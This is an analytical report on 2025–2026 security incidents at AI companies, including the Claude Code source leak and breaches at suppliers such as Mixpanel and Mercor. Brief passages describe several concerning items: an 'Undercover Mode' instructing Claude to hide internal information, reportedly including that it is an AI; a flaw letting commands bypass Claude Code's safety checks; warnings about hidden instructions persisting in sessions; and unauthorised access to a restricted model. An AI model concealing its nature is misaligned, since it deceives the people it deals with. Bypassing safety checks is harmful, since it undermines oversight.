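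But the exposed files also included a PDF for invited executives and an image about someone's parental leave, neither of which is a draft blog post. Anthropic's description also does not explain why the announcement was apparently published within the CMS. The company's phrase "one of our external CMS tools" might suggest that the supplier was at fault, but Anthropic itself had left anonymous access on.

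"Significant" fairly describes the failure of control, because thousands of unpublished files were open without a login, outsiders noticed before Anthropic did, and the first repair was incomplete. The word overstates the harm, at least on the evidence about what the files contained. Fortune would have informed readers better by saying in the headline or first paragraph that no customer data was exposed. Anthropic's statement appeared well down the article, after the explanation of the CMS.

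Nolan compared the case with accidents at other companies. In 2018, for example, Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in a public file on its website a few hours before their launch. Anthropic lost control of its announcement for longer, but the damage was similar in kind.

### What became official in April

On 7 April, twelve days after Fortune's story, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to the model for defensive work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, describes the terms, which can be set beside those in the drafts:

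| Subject | Leaked drafts | Announcement of 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mythos or Capybara | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hacking ability | Far ahead of other models | Thousands of previously unknown flaws found, some in every major operating system and browser |
| First users | Organisations that would use it to strengthen their code | Companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, plus about 40 other organisations |
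| General release | Not ready, and too expensive to run | Not planned for the Preview; similar models to follow once new safeguards exist |

Anthropic confirmed most of the leaked information within two weeks, so its competitors gained little time. Knowing that a rival has a powerful model also does not reveal how to build one. OpenAI had reportedly finished the first stage of training its own next model before the leak, so the leak can hardly have prompted that project.

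The April announcement also contained more sensitive information than the drafts. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By then, the company could present such flaws with a plan for fixing them. In March, the public learned of the danger without seeing most of that plan, which may have made the news more frightening than Anthropic intended.

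There is no sign that the leak changed the plan. The drafts already described a cautious release to defenders. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham of Anthropic attributed the final form of the launch to feedback from the model's first testers. He also said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available.

### Did the leak move share prices?

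Shares in cybersecurity companies fell on Friday 27 March, the first trading day after Fortune's story. Nolan reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable dropped 5% to 11%. Investors feared that if AI models could find and fix flaws, customers would buy fewer traditional security products.

The timing supports a connection. Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026) appeared about an hour and a half after the US market opened. But VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* (2026) attributed a wider decline in shares that day to geopolitical tension and weak consumer confidence, and said these had probably added to cybersecurity stocks' losses.

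Economists try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how a share would normally have moved that day and subtract this from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

VPN Central reported that the Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund of cybersecurity shares, fell 4.5%. The full drop overstates the leak's effect because it includes any fall caused by the wider market. For illustration, if the whole market fell 1.5% and the fund usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market, the expected fall would be 1.8%. That would leave 2.7 percentage points for the leak and any other news about the sector.

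*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that event studies measure the cost investors expect, which may differ from the real cost. They also require that there be no other important news during the period studied, which is doubtful here. The fund had already fallen a good deal in 2026, and investors had worried about the same threat in February, when Anthropic launched a security tool for programmers.

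The leak very probably lowered the price of these shares, though by less than the reported 5% to 11%. The news about Mythos moved them, and investors would have reacted to that news whether Anthropic released it by accident or on purpose. The price falls therefore don't measure how bad the security mistake was. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no share price to show directly how investors judged the company.

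Security shares fell again on Thursday 9 April, two days after the official announcement. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* cites reports linking that fall to Mythos too. This suggests the leak brought forward part of a reaction that would have happened anyway, and the details in April gave investors new worries.

### The theory of a publicity stunt

Some people suspected that Anthropic had leaked the announcement deliberately. The broker XTB raised that possibility in *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026) but offered no evidence for it. The suspicion is understandable, because the documents made Anthropic's product sound extraordinarily powerful and Fortune devoted a story to it. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some analysts saw the limited releases of such models as marketing, although most agreed that the hacking abilities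 were real.

The details point to an accident, and any benefit Anthropic got from the publicity is not evidence that it planned the leak. Somebody staging a leak would have had no reason to include an image about parental leave or details of a private retreat for executives Anthropic wanted as customers. They would probably also have corrected the subtitle with the wrong name. The announcement sat in the CMS for 13 days before Fortune reported it, which is a long time to wait for someone to find a planned leak by chance.

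The leak also hurt CrowdStrike, one of the companies whose shares fell. Eleven days later, Anthropic named it as a member of Project Glasswing. While preparing that partnership, Anthropic had an obvious reason to avoid alarming CrowdStrike's investors.

This does not rule out a deliberate leak by one employee, but there is no evidence of one. Anthropic also had little to gain from looking careless, since it presents itself as unusually cautious about dangerous technology. Its embarrassment grew five days later, when it accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*.

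## Anthropic, March 2026: the Claude Code source code

On 31 March 2026, five days after Fortune reported on the Mythos drafts, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its tool for writing software with Claude. The download included a debugging file that led to about 512,000 lines of readable source code in some 1,900 files. Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, according to ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’*.

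### How a debugging file gave away the source

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry where programmers get software packages. Its developers write the tool in the programming language TypeScript, with descriptive names and comments that explain each part. Before a release, a program called Bun compresses these files into a version that computers can run but people struggle to read.

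By default, Bun also creates a source map, a debugging file that links the bundled code to the original source. A source map can contain all of that source, and this one did. It was 59.8 megabytes, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*.

When a developer publishes a package, npm includes every file the developer has not excluded. Anthropic's exclusion list did not cover source maps, so everyone who installed version 2.1.88 also received the source code.

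Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that the source map also pointed to a zip archive in Anthropic's own cloud storage, and NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* says the code was apparently in both the package and the archive. Anthropic therefore had to close the storage as well as withdraw the package. Nobody has reported when it closed the storage.

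Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, found the source map and announced it on X. The post had more than 28 million views within days, according to The Hacker News. None of the news reports mention a private warning to Anthropic. Under coordinated disclosure, the company could have withdrawn the package before most people knew what was in it. Instead, programmers copied the code to GitHub within hours.

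### The missing rule and the manual step

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the team's release process had a few manual steps and that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly". He did not say which step, but it may have been adding the missing exclusion rule, turning off source maps or checking the finished package.

Roy Paz of LayerX Security, who had also examined the Mythos drafts, gave Fortune a more serious explanation. He thought someone had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. Nolan later updated the story with the company's comment and one source's clarifications of unspecified technical details.

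Anthropic's denial is more credible on this point, because Paz was judging from outside and Cherny's account explains the exposure without a shortcut. But the denial is not very reassuring, because if nobody bypassed the safeguards, they allowed a routine release to publish the whole source code. Paz also told Fortune that Anthropic seemed not to have a process with several checks, which fits Cherny's account better than the suggestion of a shortcut does.

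InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* lists several simple precautions. A developer can exclude source maps, preview a package's contents before publishing it, or give npm a list of the files to include. The last is the safest, because npm then leaves out any file the developer forgets to list. With an exclusion list, npm publishes any file the developer forgets, and Anthropic's website had the same weakness.

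NodeSource mentions an unresolved bug in Bun but still holds Anthropic responsible. That seems right, since a company should check what it releases before publishing it, regardless of what its tools are supposed to do.

### "Human error" as an explanation

Anthropic described the leak as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". It had also blamed human error for the earlier website exposure. Cherny was more informative, writing that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and that the cause lies in the process, the culture or the infrastructure.

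The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Attributing the leak to human error suggests more training or care, but doesn't explain why nothing caught the mistake. If the process was also at fault, that suggests changing it so that one forgotten step cannot publish the source code.

The explanation is also weaker because Anthropic had made a similar mistake before. In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code and how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic withdrew that version too. According to InfoQ, several packages in 2025 contained full source maps, and the 2026 leak was reportedly the third of its kind. Even if the first leak was bad luck, Anthropic should have had an automatic check for source maps after the second.

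Cherny said the team had made "a few improvements to the automation" and planned more. He also argued for finding ways to "go faster, rather than introducing more process", and proposed having Claude check the results, according to NineTwoThree's *What Claude Code's Leak Revealed About AI Engineering*. More automation is a sensible response to a forgotten manual step, but a short script that blocks the release of any package containing a source map would prevent this mistake more reliably than a check by Claude.

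Anthropic warned in its October 2026 share prospectus that misbehaving models could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems, because they write "a large and growing share of our code", as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. There is no evidence that Claude caused the March leak.

### What was in the code

The leaked code was a harness, the software that connects a model to an application. The harness gives Claude tools for tasks such as reading files and running commands, and controls when Claude may use them. It also determines what information Claude receives and how several copies of Claude can divide up a job. InfoQ counted roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission controls.

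The code also revealed features that Anthropic had not released:

- KAIROS, a mode in which Claude Code keeps working in the background without waiting for instructions
- a "dream" feature that reorganises the tool's stored notes about a project while the user is idle
- ULTRAPLAN, apparently for moving complicated planning to Anthropic's servers
- Buddy, a virtual pet that responds to the user's programming

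Two other parts of the code were more awkward for the company. "Undercover Mode" told Claude not to reveal Anthropic's internal information when it contributed to public software projects. According to InfoQ, that included the fact that Claude was an AI. The other part inserted descriptions of fake tools into data that competitors might collect, which was meant to stop them from training their own models on Claude's output, a practice called distillation.

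The code did not include model weights. Anthropic said that the leak involved no "sensitive customer data or credentials". This does not rule out less sensitive customer data, but a program that every customer downloads is unlikely to contain customer records, and nobody has reported finding any.

People disagreed about how much Anthropic had lost. Axios wrote that the leak would not sink the company but gave competitors "a free engineering education". One commenter quoted by InfoQ said that anyone who wanted the code already had it, because the compressed version was public and some of its instructions to the model were readable. Before the leak, outsiders had indeed worked out much of how Claude Code operated.

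The leak saved competitors work, although the commenter was right that the compressed code had never been secret. The original names and comments can show why the developers made a choice, which is hard to work out from compressed code. The product plans may have lost value faster than the engineering, since some unreleased features appeared to be finished and Anthropic would have revealed them at launch.

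Nolan judged this leak potentially more damaging to Anthropic than the Mythos drafts. That seems correct, because the drafts revealed to competitors that a powerful model was coming, while the code revealed how to build part of a successful product.

### "Not a security breach"

Anthropic's phrase is accurate if "breach" means an intrusion. Nobody bypassed any access controls, because npm delivered the file to everyone who downloaded the package. The leak also does not seem to have been a personal data breach under EU law.

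But Anthropic contrasted a breach with human error, and an incident can be both, as OpenAI's bug of March 2023 was. The Claude Code leak fell outside the EU definition of a breach because of the type of material exposed, not because someone had made a mistake.

The leak was a security failure in the ordinary sense, since Anthropic meant to keep the code confidential and did not. IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026) reports that IANS's security advisers considered control over releases a frontline security priority. The most accurate term for the leak is "accidental exposure of source code." Anthropic's wording usefully told customers that they had no reason to change their passwords because of the leak, but it made the failure sound more like a software release problem than a security failure.

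### The takedown of 8,100 repositories

Anthropic withdrew version 2.1.88 from npm and then tried to remove the copies on GitHub using the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law protects a website from liability for its users' copyright violations if the site promptly removes material after a valid notice from the copyright owner. The owner can send the notice without a judge's approval.

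On GitHub, each project lives in a repository. Users can make their own linked copy, called a fork, and often change it. GitHub used to disable all linked copies automatically when it disabled one. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* explains that the company later began requiring copyright owners to investigate and name each fork, because forks can differ in important ways.

As an exception for large networks, GitHub can disable a whole network if it has more than 100 repositories and the copyright owner alleges that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the original. Anthropic made that allegation about a repository called nirholas/claude-code, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That figure refers to disabled repositories, although heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes it as the number of requests.

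Some of those repositories contained nothing from the leak. Anthropic has a public Claude Code repository for material such as examples and documentation, and developers who had forked it received takedown notices. One developer, known as Theo, had only edited a "skill", a set of instructions for the tool. The leaked copy probably belonged to the same network as the public repository, which would explain why GitHub's rule applied to these forks.

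Cherny said this "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Anthropic reduced its claim to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. That is about 1.2% of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, described the original takedown as abuse and said it was not legal to file a notice against something that infringes no copyright. The complaint about the takedown's effect is fair, but the legal claim goes too far. The DMCA makes people liable for knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a notice, so an honest mistake does not make the sender liable.

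Anthropic had used the same exception after the 2025 leak. GitHub (2025) published two notices from 10 March 2025. In one, Anthropic's representative based the allegation on a "representative number of forks" rather than on checking every one. The other covered a smaller network.

| Action | Repositories covered | How GitHub or Anthropic chose them |
|---|---|---|
| First notice of 10 March 2025 | 438 | Whole network, under the rule for more than 100 repositories |
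| Second notice of 10 March 2025 | 15 | Whole network, after Anthropic had named all known forks |
| Notice after the leak of March 2026 | About 8,100 | Whole network, under the rule for more than 100 repositories |
| Reduced claim of 2026 | 97 | One repository and 96 forks named by Anthropic |

Checking a sample is reasonable only when every fork is a copy of the same leaked code. A sample drawn mainly from the leaked copies would not reveal that the network also contains projects without that code. Anthropic had reason to act quickly, but it could have asked GitHub to remove the copies it had confirmed and then added others.

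The takedown also failed to remove the code from GitHub. The Hacker News reported in early April that one public repository still offered it and had more than 82,000 forks. *Inside Claude Code* reports more than 40,000 forks before removal. The counts may refer to different repositories or times, but both far exceed the size of the network GitHub disabled.

### Rewrites and code written by AI

Anthropic's notices also did not cover rewrites of the program. The best-known rewrite, Claw-Code, recreated the main structure in Python, another programming language. heise online attributes it to the Korean developer Sigrid Jin, with help from OpenAI's Codex, and calls it the fastest-growing repository in GitHub's history. PiunikaWeb describes what seems to be the same project under the name OpenCode.

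Copyright protects the way someone has written a program, but not the ideas behind it. A developer who learns how Claude Code manages its memory may write a new program that does the same thing. Claw-Code's makers say their project contains none of Anthropic's files.

That does not settle the matter, because US copyright also covers adaptations, including translations. If someone gives the leaked code to an AI model and asks for the same program in Python, the result could be close enough to infringe. Companies that want to copy a product's behaviour safely often have one team study the product and describe what it does, while another writes new code without seeing the original. Someone who rewrote leaked code overnight would have difficulty showing that kind of separation.

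Anthropic may not own the copyright in all of its own code. heise online cites reports that Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code. US courts have held that work created entirely by AI has no copyright, because copyright requires a human author. The law firm Venable advises in *When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026) that code largely created by an AI system is not protected, but that human selection, arrangement and editing may be.

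Even if the 90% figure is right, Anthropic probably has some copyright protection. The remaining tenth of the 512,000 lines is about 51,000 lines, which is a large program. People at Anthropic may also have chosen and arranged what Claude produced. Someone who copied the entire source code would have copied those human contributions too, so the notices against exact copies seem well founded.

The argument is much harder to make against a rewrite. Anthropic would have to show that the new program copied protected parts of the old one, and it might first have to establish which parts of the old program people had written. Few software teams keep records that would make this easy. A company that uses AI to write more of its code may therefore be less able to rely on copyright after a leak.

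Trade secret law does not require a human author, but it protects only information that is still secret. It is difficult to argue that code is still secret after thousands of people have copied it, though someone who knowingly used leaked material might still face a claim.

IANS concluded that the takedowns failed to contain the damage, because the rewrites kept the design public. The failure was probably unavoidable once the code had spread, because AI tools could reproduce the main design faster than Anthropic's lawyers could remove the copies. The takedowns also harmed the innocent developers.

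### Criminals use the leak as bait

Within 24 hours of the leak, criminals were offering fake copies of the code on GitHub. Some appeared near the top of Google's results for searches such as "leaked Claude Code source". The pages promised the code or free access to paid features, but the download installed malware. One program stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions. Another let the criminals send their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

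Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two distributed malware. The other 102 were not necessarily safe, but two confirmed cases are not evidence that most copies were malicious. Trend Micro sells protection against such attacks and did not estimate the number of victims.

Anthropic bears limited responsibility for this. Trend Micro believes the same group had probably been at work since February 2026, using the names of more than 25 products as bait. The criminals needed only a subject that many people were searching for, not anything in the leaked code. Without the leak they would probably have kept using other names, although this one attracted programmers, whose computers often hold valuable credentials.

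Reports also linked other security problems to the leak too readily. A user had registered five package names from the leaked code on npm. The security researcher Clément Dumas warned that this could be the first step in an attack on people trying to build the program, since the owner of a name can later put malware in the package. The Hacker News then updated its story to report that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself to prevent such an attack.

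On the same day as the leak, attackers put malware into axios, a popular software library that Claude Code depends on. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a period of about three hours may have been at risk. The attackers had broken into a separate project, and the timing was a coincidence.

### Did the code help anyone find a flaw?

Security specialists expected attackers to study the code for weaknesses. According to Ghaffary and Anderson, in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*, the AI security company Straiker warned that attackers could write hidden instructions that would persist through a long session with the tool. Paz thought details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers work around its safeguards.

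Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical flaw that let some commands bypass Claude Code's safety checks, according to notes by pete-builds (2026). The timing suggests the leaked code may have helped, but the notes do not show how Adversa AI found the flaw. Its researchers could also have found it in the compressed code or by testing the program.

It is unclear whether the leak made Claude Code's users less safe. Readable code helps defenders as well as attackers, and many secure programs have public source code. Companies that publish code deliberately can prepare by reviewing it first and inviting reports of flaws. Anthropic had no time to prepare, so any added risk was probably greatest in the first few weeks.

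### A letter from Congress

On 2 April, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat in the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the leaks. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*, Gottheimer called Claude a critical part of national security operations and warned, "If it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge".

Gottheimer asked Anthropic to explain the leaks and why it had weakened some of its internal safety rules. He also asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and its exposure to further attacks. He wanted the company to do more to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from distilling its models, and he worried that attackers would use Mythos.

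Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply. Its statement in Axios's article came two days before the letter. On 18 May, Gottheimer praised Anthropic for acting on concerns he had raised in a different letter, about confidentiality agreements that stopped members of Project Glasswing from warning others of software flaws (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026).

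On 27 February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and given departments such as the Department of War six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Gottheimer opposed that decision. His description of Claude's importance was plausible, since some departments could still have been using it in April, but official policy was to replace it.

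His main warning confuses the harness with the model. Someone with the leaked code could build a tool like Claude Code, but would still need Claude or another capable model to run it. Copying Claude itself would require the weights, which did not leak. Harness code was also not a national secret, since OpenAI and Google had deliberately published the code of their own command-line coding tools in 2025.

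Gottheimer had a better argument about distillation. The code revealed that Anthropic used fake tools to spoil the data that competitors might collect, and a competitor who knows about these tools can filter them out. The leak therefore weakened one of Anthropic's defences against distillation, though the company could respond by changing its method.

Michael Bell of the security company Suzu Labs raised another possible risk to the government in CPO Magazine. Bell pointed out that Claude Code collects information about the user's device and session when it starts, and that certain settings can extend this to full conversations and file contents. The code also contained a sign-in route for government customers, which Bell took as confirmation that they used the same underlying program. Such details might help an adversary plan an attack on a government office.

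Bell acknowledged not knowing whether Anthropic had added protections to the government version. The product already collected this data before the leak, so a department that objected to it would have had the same reason to object in February. Bell also described the data collection as what the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label "looks like in code". That is misleading, because the label followed a dispute over whether the military could use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

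## Scale AI and Mixpanel: exposure through suppliers

Anthropic made both of its March 2026 mistakes itself, even though an outside company supplied the CMS. In other cases, the material got out through a company the lab had given it to. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had left working documents for Meta, Google, xAI and other clients open to anyone with the link. Five months later, an attacker took the names and email addresses of OpenAI customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company.

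Scale AI exposed documents by accident, whereas an intruder got into Mixpanel's systems. The labs were in much the same position in both cases, because they could not restrict access to Scale's documents or detect the intruder at Mixpanel.

### Why labs hand over sensitive material

Part of a model's training data comes from people who write example answers, compare two replies or mark a model's mistakes. Data companies recruit and pay many of these people for the labs. A lab has to tell the data company what its model does badly and what a good answer looks like, so anyone who reads the instructions can tell roughly what the lab is working on. Mercor (2026), one of Scale's competitors, says it has nearly five million experts. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a single supplier can hold material from several rivals.

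Analytics companies receive records of who visits a lab's website and what they do there. Outside evaluators get access to its models before release, and cloud companies store its files. Business software can also give outsiders access to a lab's systems. AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

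Small risks add up over many suppliers. If a lab has n suppliers and each has a probability p of a serious incident in a given year, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a lab has 30 suppliers and each has a 5% chance of an incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 79%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that incidents are independent, which they aren't. In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor by planting malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many AI companies use. Shared tools like this make incidents cluster, so a lab may go a year without one and then learn of incidents at several suppliers in the same week.

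### Scale AI's open documents

Scale kept its instructions for contractors in Google Docs. Its staff often let anyone with a document's link open it, instead of limiting access to specific people.

A data company may add hundreds of contractors to a project one week and move them to another the next. Many use private email addresses and have no account on the company's systems. A link that anyone can open gives them all access immediately. If access is limited to named people, somebody has to keep adding names, and a contractor who isn't on the list can't start work.

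But the link doesn't identify the reader, so a contractor who leaves the project can still open the document, and the company can't remove that person's access without changing everyone's. Contractors also help each other in group chats and forums, where they can easily share a link with people outside the project. If one set of instructions links to others with the same setting, a stranger who gets the first link can open those too. If the setting also allows editing, a stranger could change the instructions and spoil the data that contractors produce from them.

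Scale's staff were deciding how to share their clients' confidential material, whereas the people who pressed "share" in the chatbot cases of 2025 and 2026 were at least deciding about their own conversations. Scale's clients probably had no idea which setting the staff used.

Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had switched off public sharing from the systems it managed. Unlike Anthropic's first repair of its website, this also covered documents the journalists had not found. But contractors who need quick access will look for another shortcut unless the company gives them a convenient way to log in.

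The dates don't support reading OpenAI's departure from Scale as a judgment on its security. OpenAI was already phasing out its work with Scale before Business Insider's report, as Metz (2025) reported in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. Meta had invested billions of dollars in Scale days earlier and hired its founder. For Meta's rivals, a supplier partly owned by a competitor was arguably a bigger worry than exposure to anyone with a link.

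Mercor later said that many of its customers use a safer arrangement, in which the experts work on the customer's own platform and Mercor stores less of the customer's material. The lab has to manage thousands of outside accounts, but it can close them itself and see what each user opened.

### Mixpanel: who knew what, and when

OpenAI used Mixpanel to study how people used its API website, where developers manage their accounts. The attack on Mixpanel began with smishing (phishing by text message). The dates below come from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*.

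| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 November | Mixpanel detected the smishing campaign |
| 9 November | Mixpanel learned that an attacker had got in and exported a set of customer data |
| Date not published | Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data |
| 26 November | OpenAI published its notice and was contacting users |
| 27 November | Mixpanel published its own statement |
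| 19 December | OpenAI added that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users |

Mixpanel took 16 days to hand the data over to OpenAI, which went public one day later. On those figures, the supplier caused nearly all of the delay. The missing date of Mixpanel's first contact with OpenAI could change that judgment a little. If it was 10 November, OpenAI knew for two weeks that something was wrong and could have given users a general warning. But without the data, it could not have told them who was affected or what the attacker had taken.

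The date also matters under the GDPR. A supplier that handles personal data for a client must tell the client of a breach without undue delay. Under the EDPB's guidance, the client's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when the supplier informs the client. A slow supplier can therefore leave people uninformed for weeks without the client missing its deadline.

The exported data may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites and account IDs. OpenAI said that no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details were exposed. ENISA's formula gives the theft a score of 2 (1 × 1, plus 0.5 for unknown recipients and 0.5 for malicious intent), at the bottom of the medium band. If Mixpanel had leaked the same fields by accident, the score would be 1.5, which is low. The extra half point seems right, because someone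 who steals a list of developers' email addresses probably means to use it, and a developer who falls for a fake message from OpenAI may hand over a valuable API key.

OpenAI's notice was far more useful than Mixpanel's, which named no customers and did not describe the data. Mixpanel also told readers that anyone it had not contacted was unaffected. It meant its own customers, which are businesses, but a developer whose details it held on OpenAI's behalf could have wrongly concluded that they were unaffected too.

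OpenAI's first version was also flawed because it described the people affected only as API users. The correction of 19 December added people who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer website with a ChatGPT account. OpenAI said it had notified all of them in its original messages. If so, the mistake did not harm them, but other readers were misinformed for three weeks about who was affected.

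OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider security reviews of its suppliers and raised its requirements for them. Dropping Mixpanel prevents further exposure there, but other suppliers may also learn that they could lose a famous customer by admitting an intrusion, which gives them a reason to wait until they are certain. A contract that sets a short deadline for the first warning would address the delay more directly.

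OpenAI accurately stated in its notice that "This was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", but it had decided what data to send to Mixpanel. An analytics company can count visits and follow a user through a website using a random number instead of a name. If Mixpanel had held only such numbers, the attacker would have got very little. OpenAI therefore shares responsibility for what the attacker found, although Mixpanel is responsible for the intrusion.

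### When one leak helps open the next door

In two cases in 2026, material taken from one supplier reportedly helped outsiders reach something at another company.

The intruders were in Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor.

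According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic did not publicly confirm the part about Mercor. The headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's story wrongly describes the group as having "leaked" Mythos. The group used the model on someone else's computers, and there is no sign that it obtained the weights. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for attacks.

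David Lindner of Contrast Security told Fortune that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. The incident shows that access was easier than Anthropic intended, and a government would have more resources than a group of hobbyists, but nobody has shown that any government got in. Lindner was more persuasive in arguing that some unauthorised access was bound to happen, because about 40 companies had the model and thousands of their employees could probably reach it.

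In June Mercor reported that the effect on its customers' information had been "very limited". That could be true, but if Bloomberg is right, the exposure may still have mattered, because a small piece of information can be very useful to someone who already has most of the others. ENISA's formula does not account for this. It scores each breach separately, so an assessor would not see what the two incidents made possible together.

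The second case began at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. Fireworks discovered one intrusion on 6 October 2026, and on 24 October attackers reached its development machines through a cloud provider (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The coding company Cursor traced a breach of its extension marketplace to a stolen Fireworks credential. On 29 October, a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available there for about eleven hours, exposing as many as 5,000 developers (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

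According to David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, the damage spread because the data the attackers reached contained more credentials. Fireworks could cancel its own keys but not the credentials that belonged to Cursor, which it may not have known were there. Companies can limit this kind of spread by removing passwords and keys from stored records and giving each supplier a key that opens only what that supplier needs.

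Uber's alerts did not go off when an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read drivers' licence data. The credentials were valid, so the access presumably looked like ordinary work by a supplier.

In *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, gives an unusually precise account of what Fireworks told it. Fireworks first warned Notion on the evening of 2 November, about artificial test data only. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there a day later. On 6 November Fireworks warned that customer data might also be involved, and on 8 November it confirmed the final dataset, which included transcripts of AI chats. Notion told the affected customers on 9 November.

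Like OpenAI, Notion needed one day once it had the full data. Its experience also suggests that companies should be cautious about a supplier's first report. If Notion had accepted the reassuring version and waited, it would have stayed connected to Fireworks for at least three more days. But disconnecting could not recover the transcripts that attackers had already copied, and the malicious extension had appeared at Cursor by the time of the first warning.

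### Who answers for a supplier's mistake?

Readers of incident coverage usually see the best-known company's name first. Coverage of the Cursor incident mentions Anthropic because criminals imitated its product, but nobody has suggested that Anthropic's own security failed. SecurityWeek's headline on Mixpanel was fairer because it named both the company whose users were affected and the company the attacker broke into.

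The duty to tell people doesn't always fall on the company that made the mistake. In these cases, the notices mostly came from whoever dealt with the affected people directly:

| Where it happened | People affected | Who told them |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | OpenAI's API customers and some ChatGPT users | OpenAI |
| Mercor | Experts whom Mercor had recruited | Mercor |
| Fireworks | Uber's drivers | Uber |
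| Fireworks | Notion's customers | Notion |

Uber also filed breach notices with several US states, three of which listed at least 7,870 people in total, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026). It makes sense for Uber to notify the drivers, because a driver who has never heard of Fireworks might mistake a letter from it for a scam. But the company writing the letter has to rely on the supplier for most of the facts.

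Mercor emailed its experts about the investigation in April but did not tell them whether their own data was involved until 25 June, 87 days after the intruders' access ended. It said the delay was needed to ensure accuracy. It described the people whose sensitive information was affected as "a very limited subset" and gave no number. Mercor has nearly five million experts, so even 1% would be almost 50,000 people. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a class action over the breach covered more than 40,000 people, though that figure is an unproven claim from the lawsuit.

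The labs' reactions to Mercor are also hard to interpret. Meta suspended its work in early April, while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, but Meta had ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Both statements can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Continued business is weak evidence of good security, since a lab mid-project may be unable to quickly replace a supplier with thousands of trained specialists.

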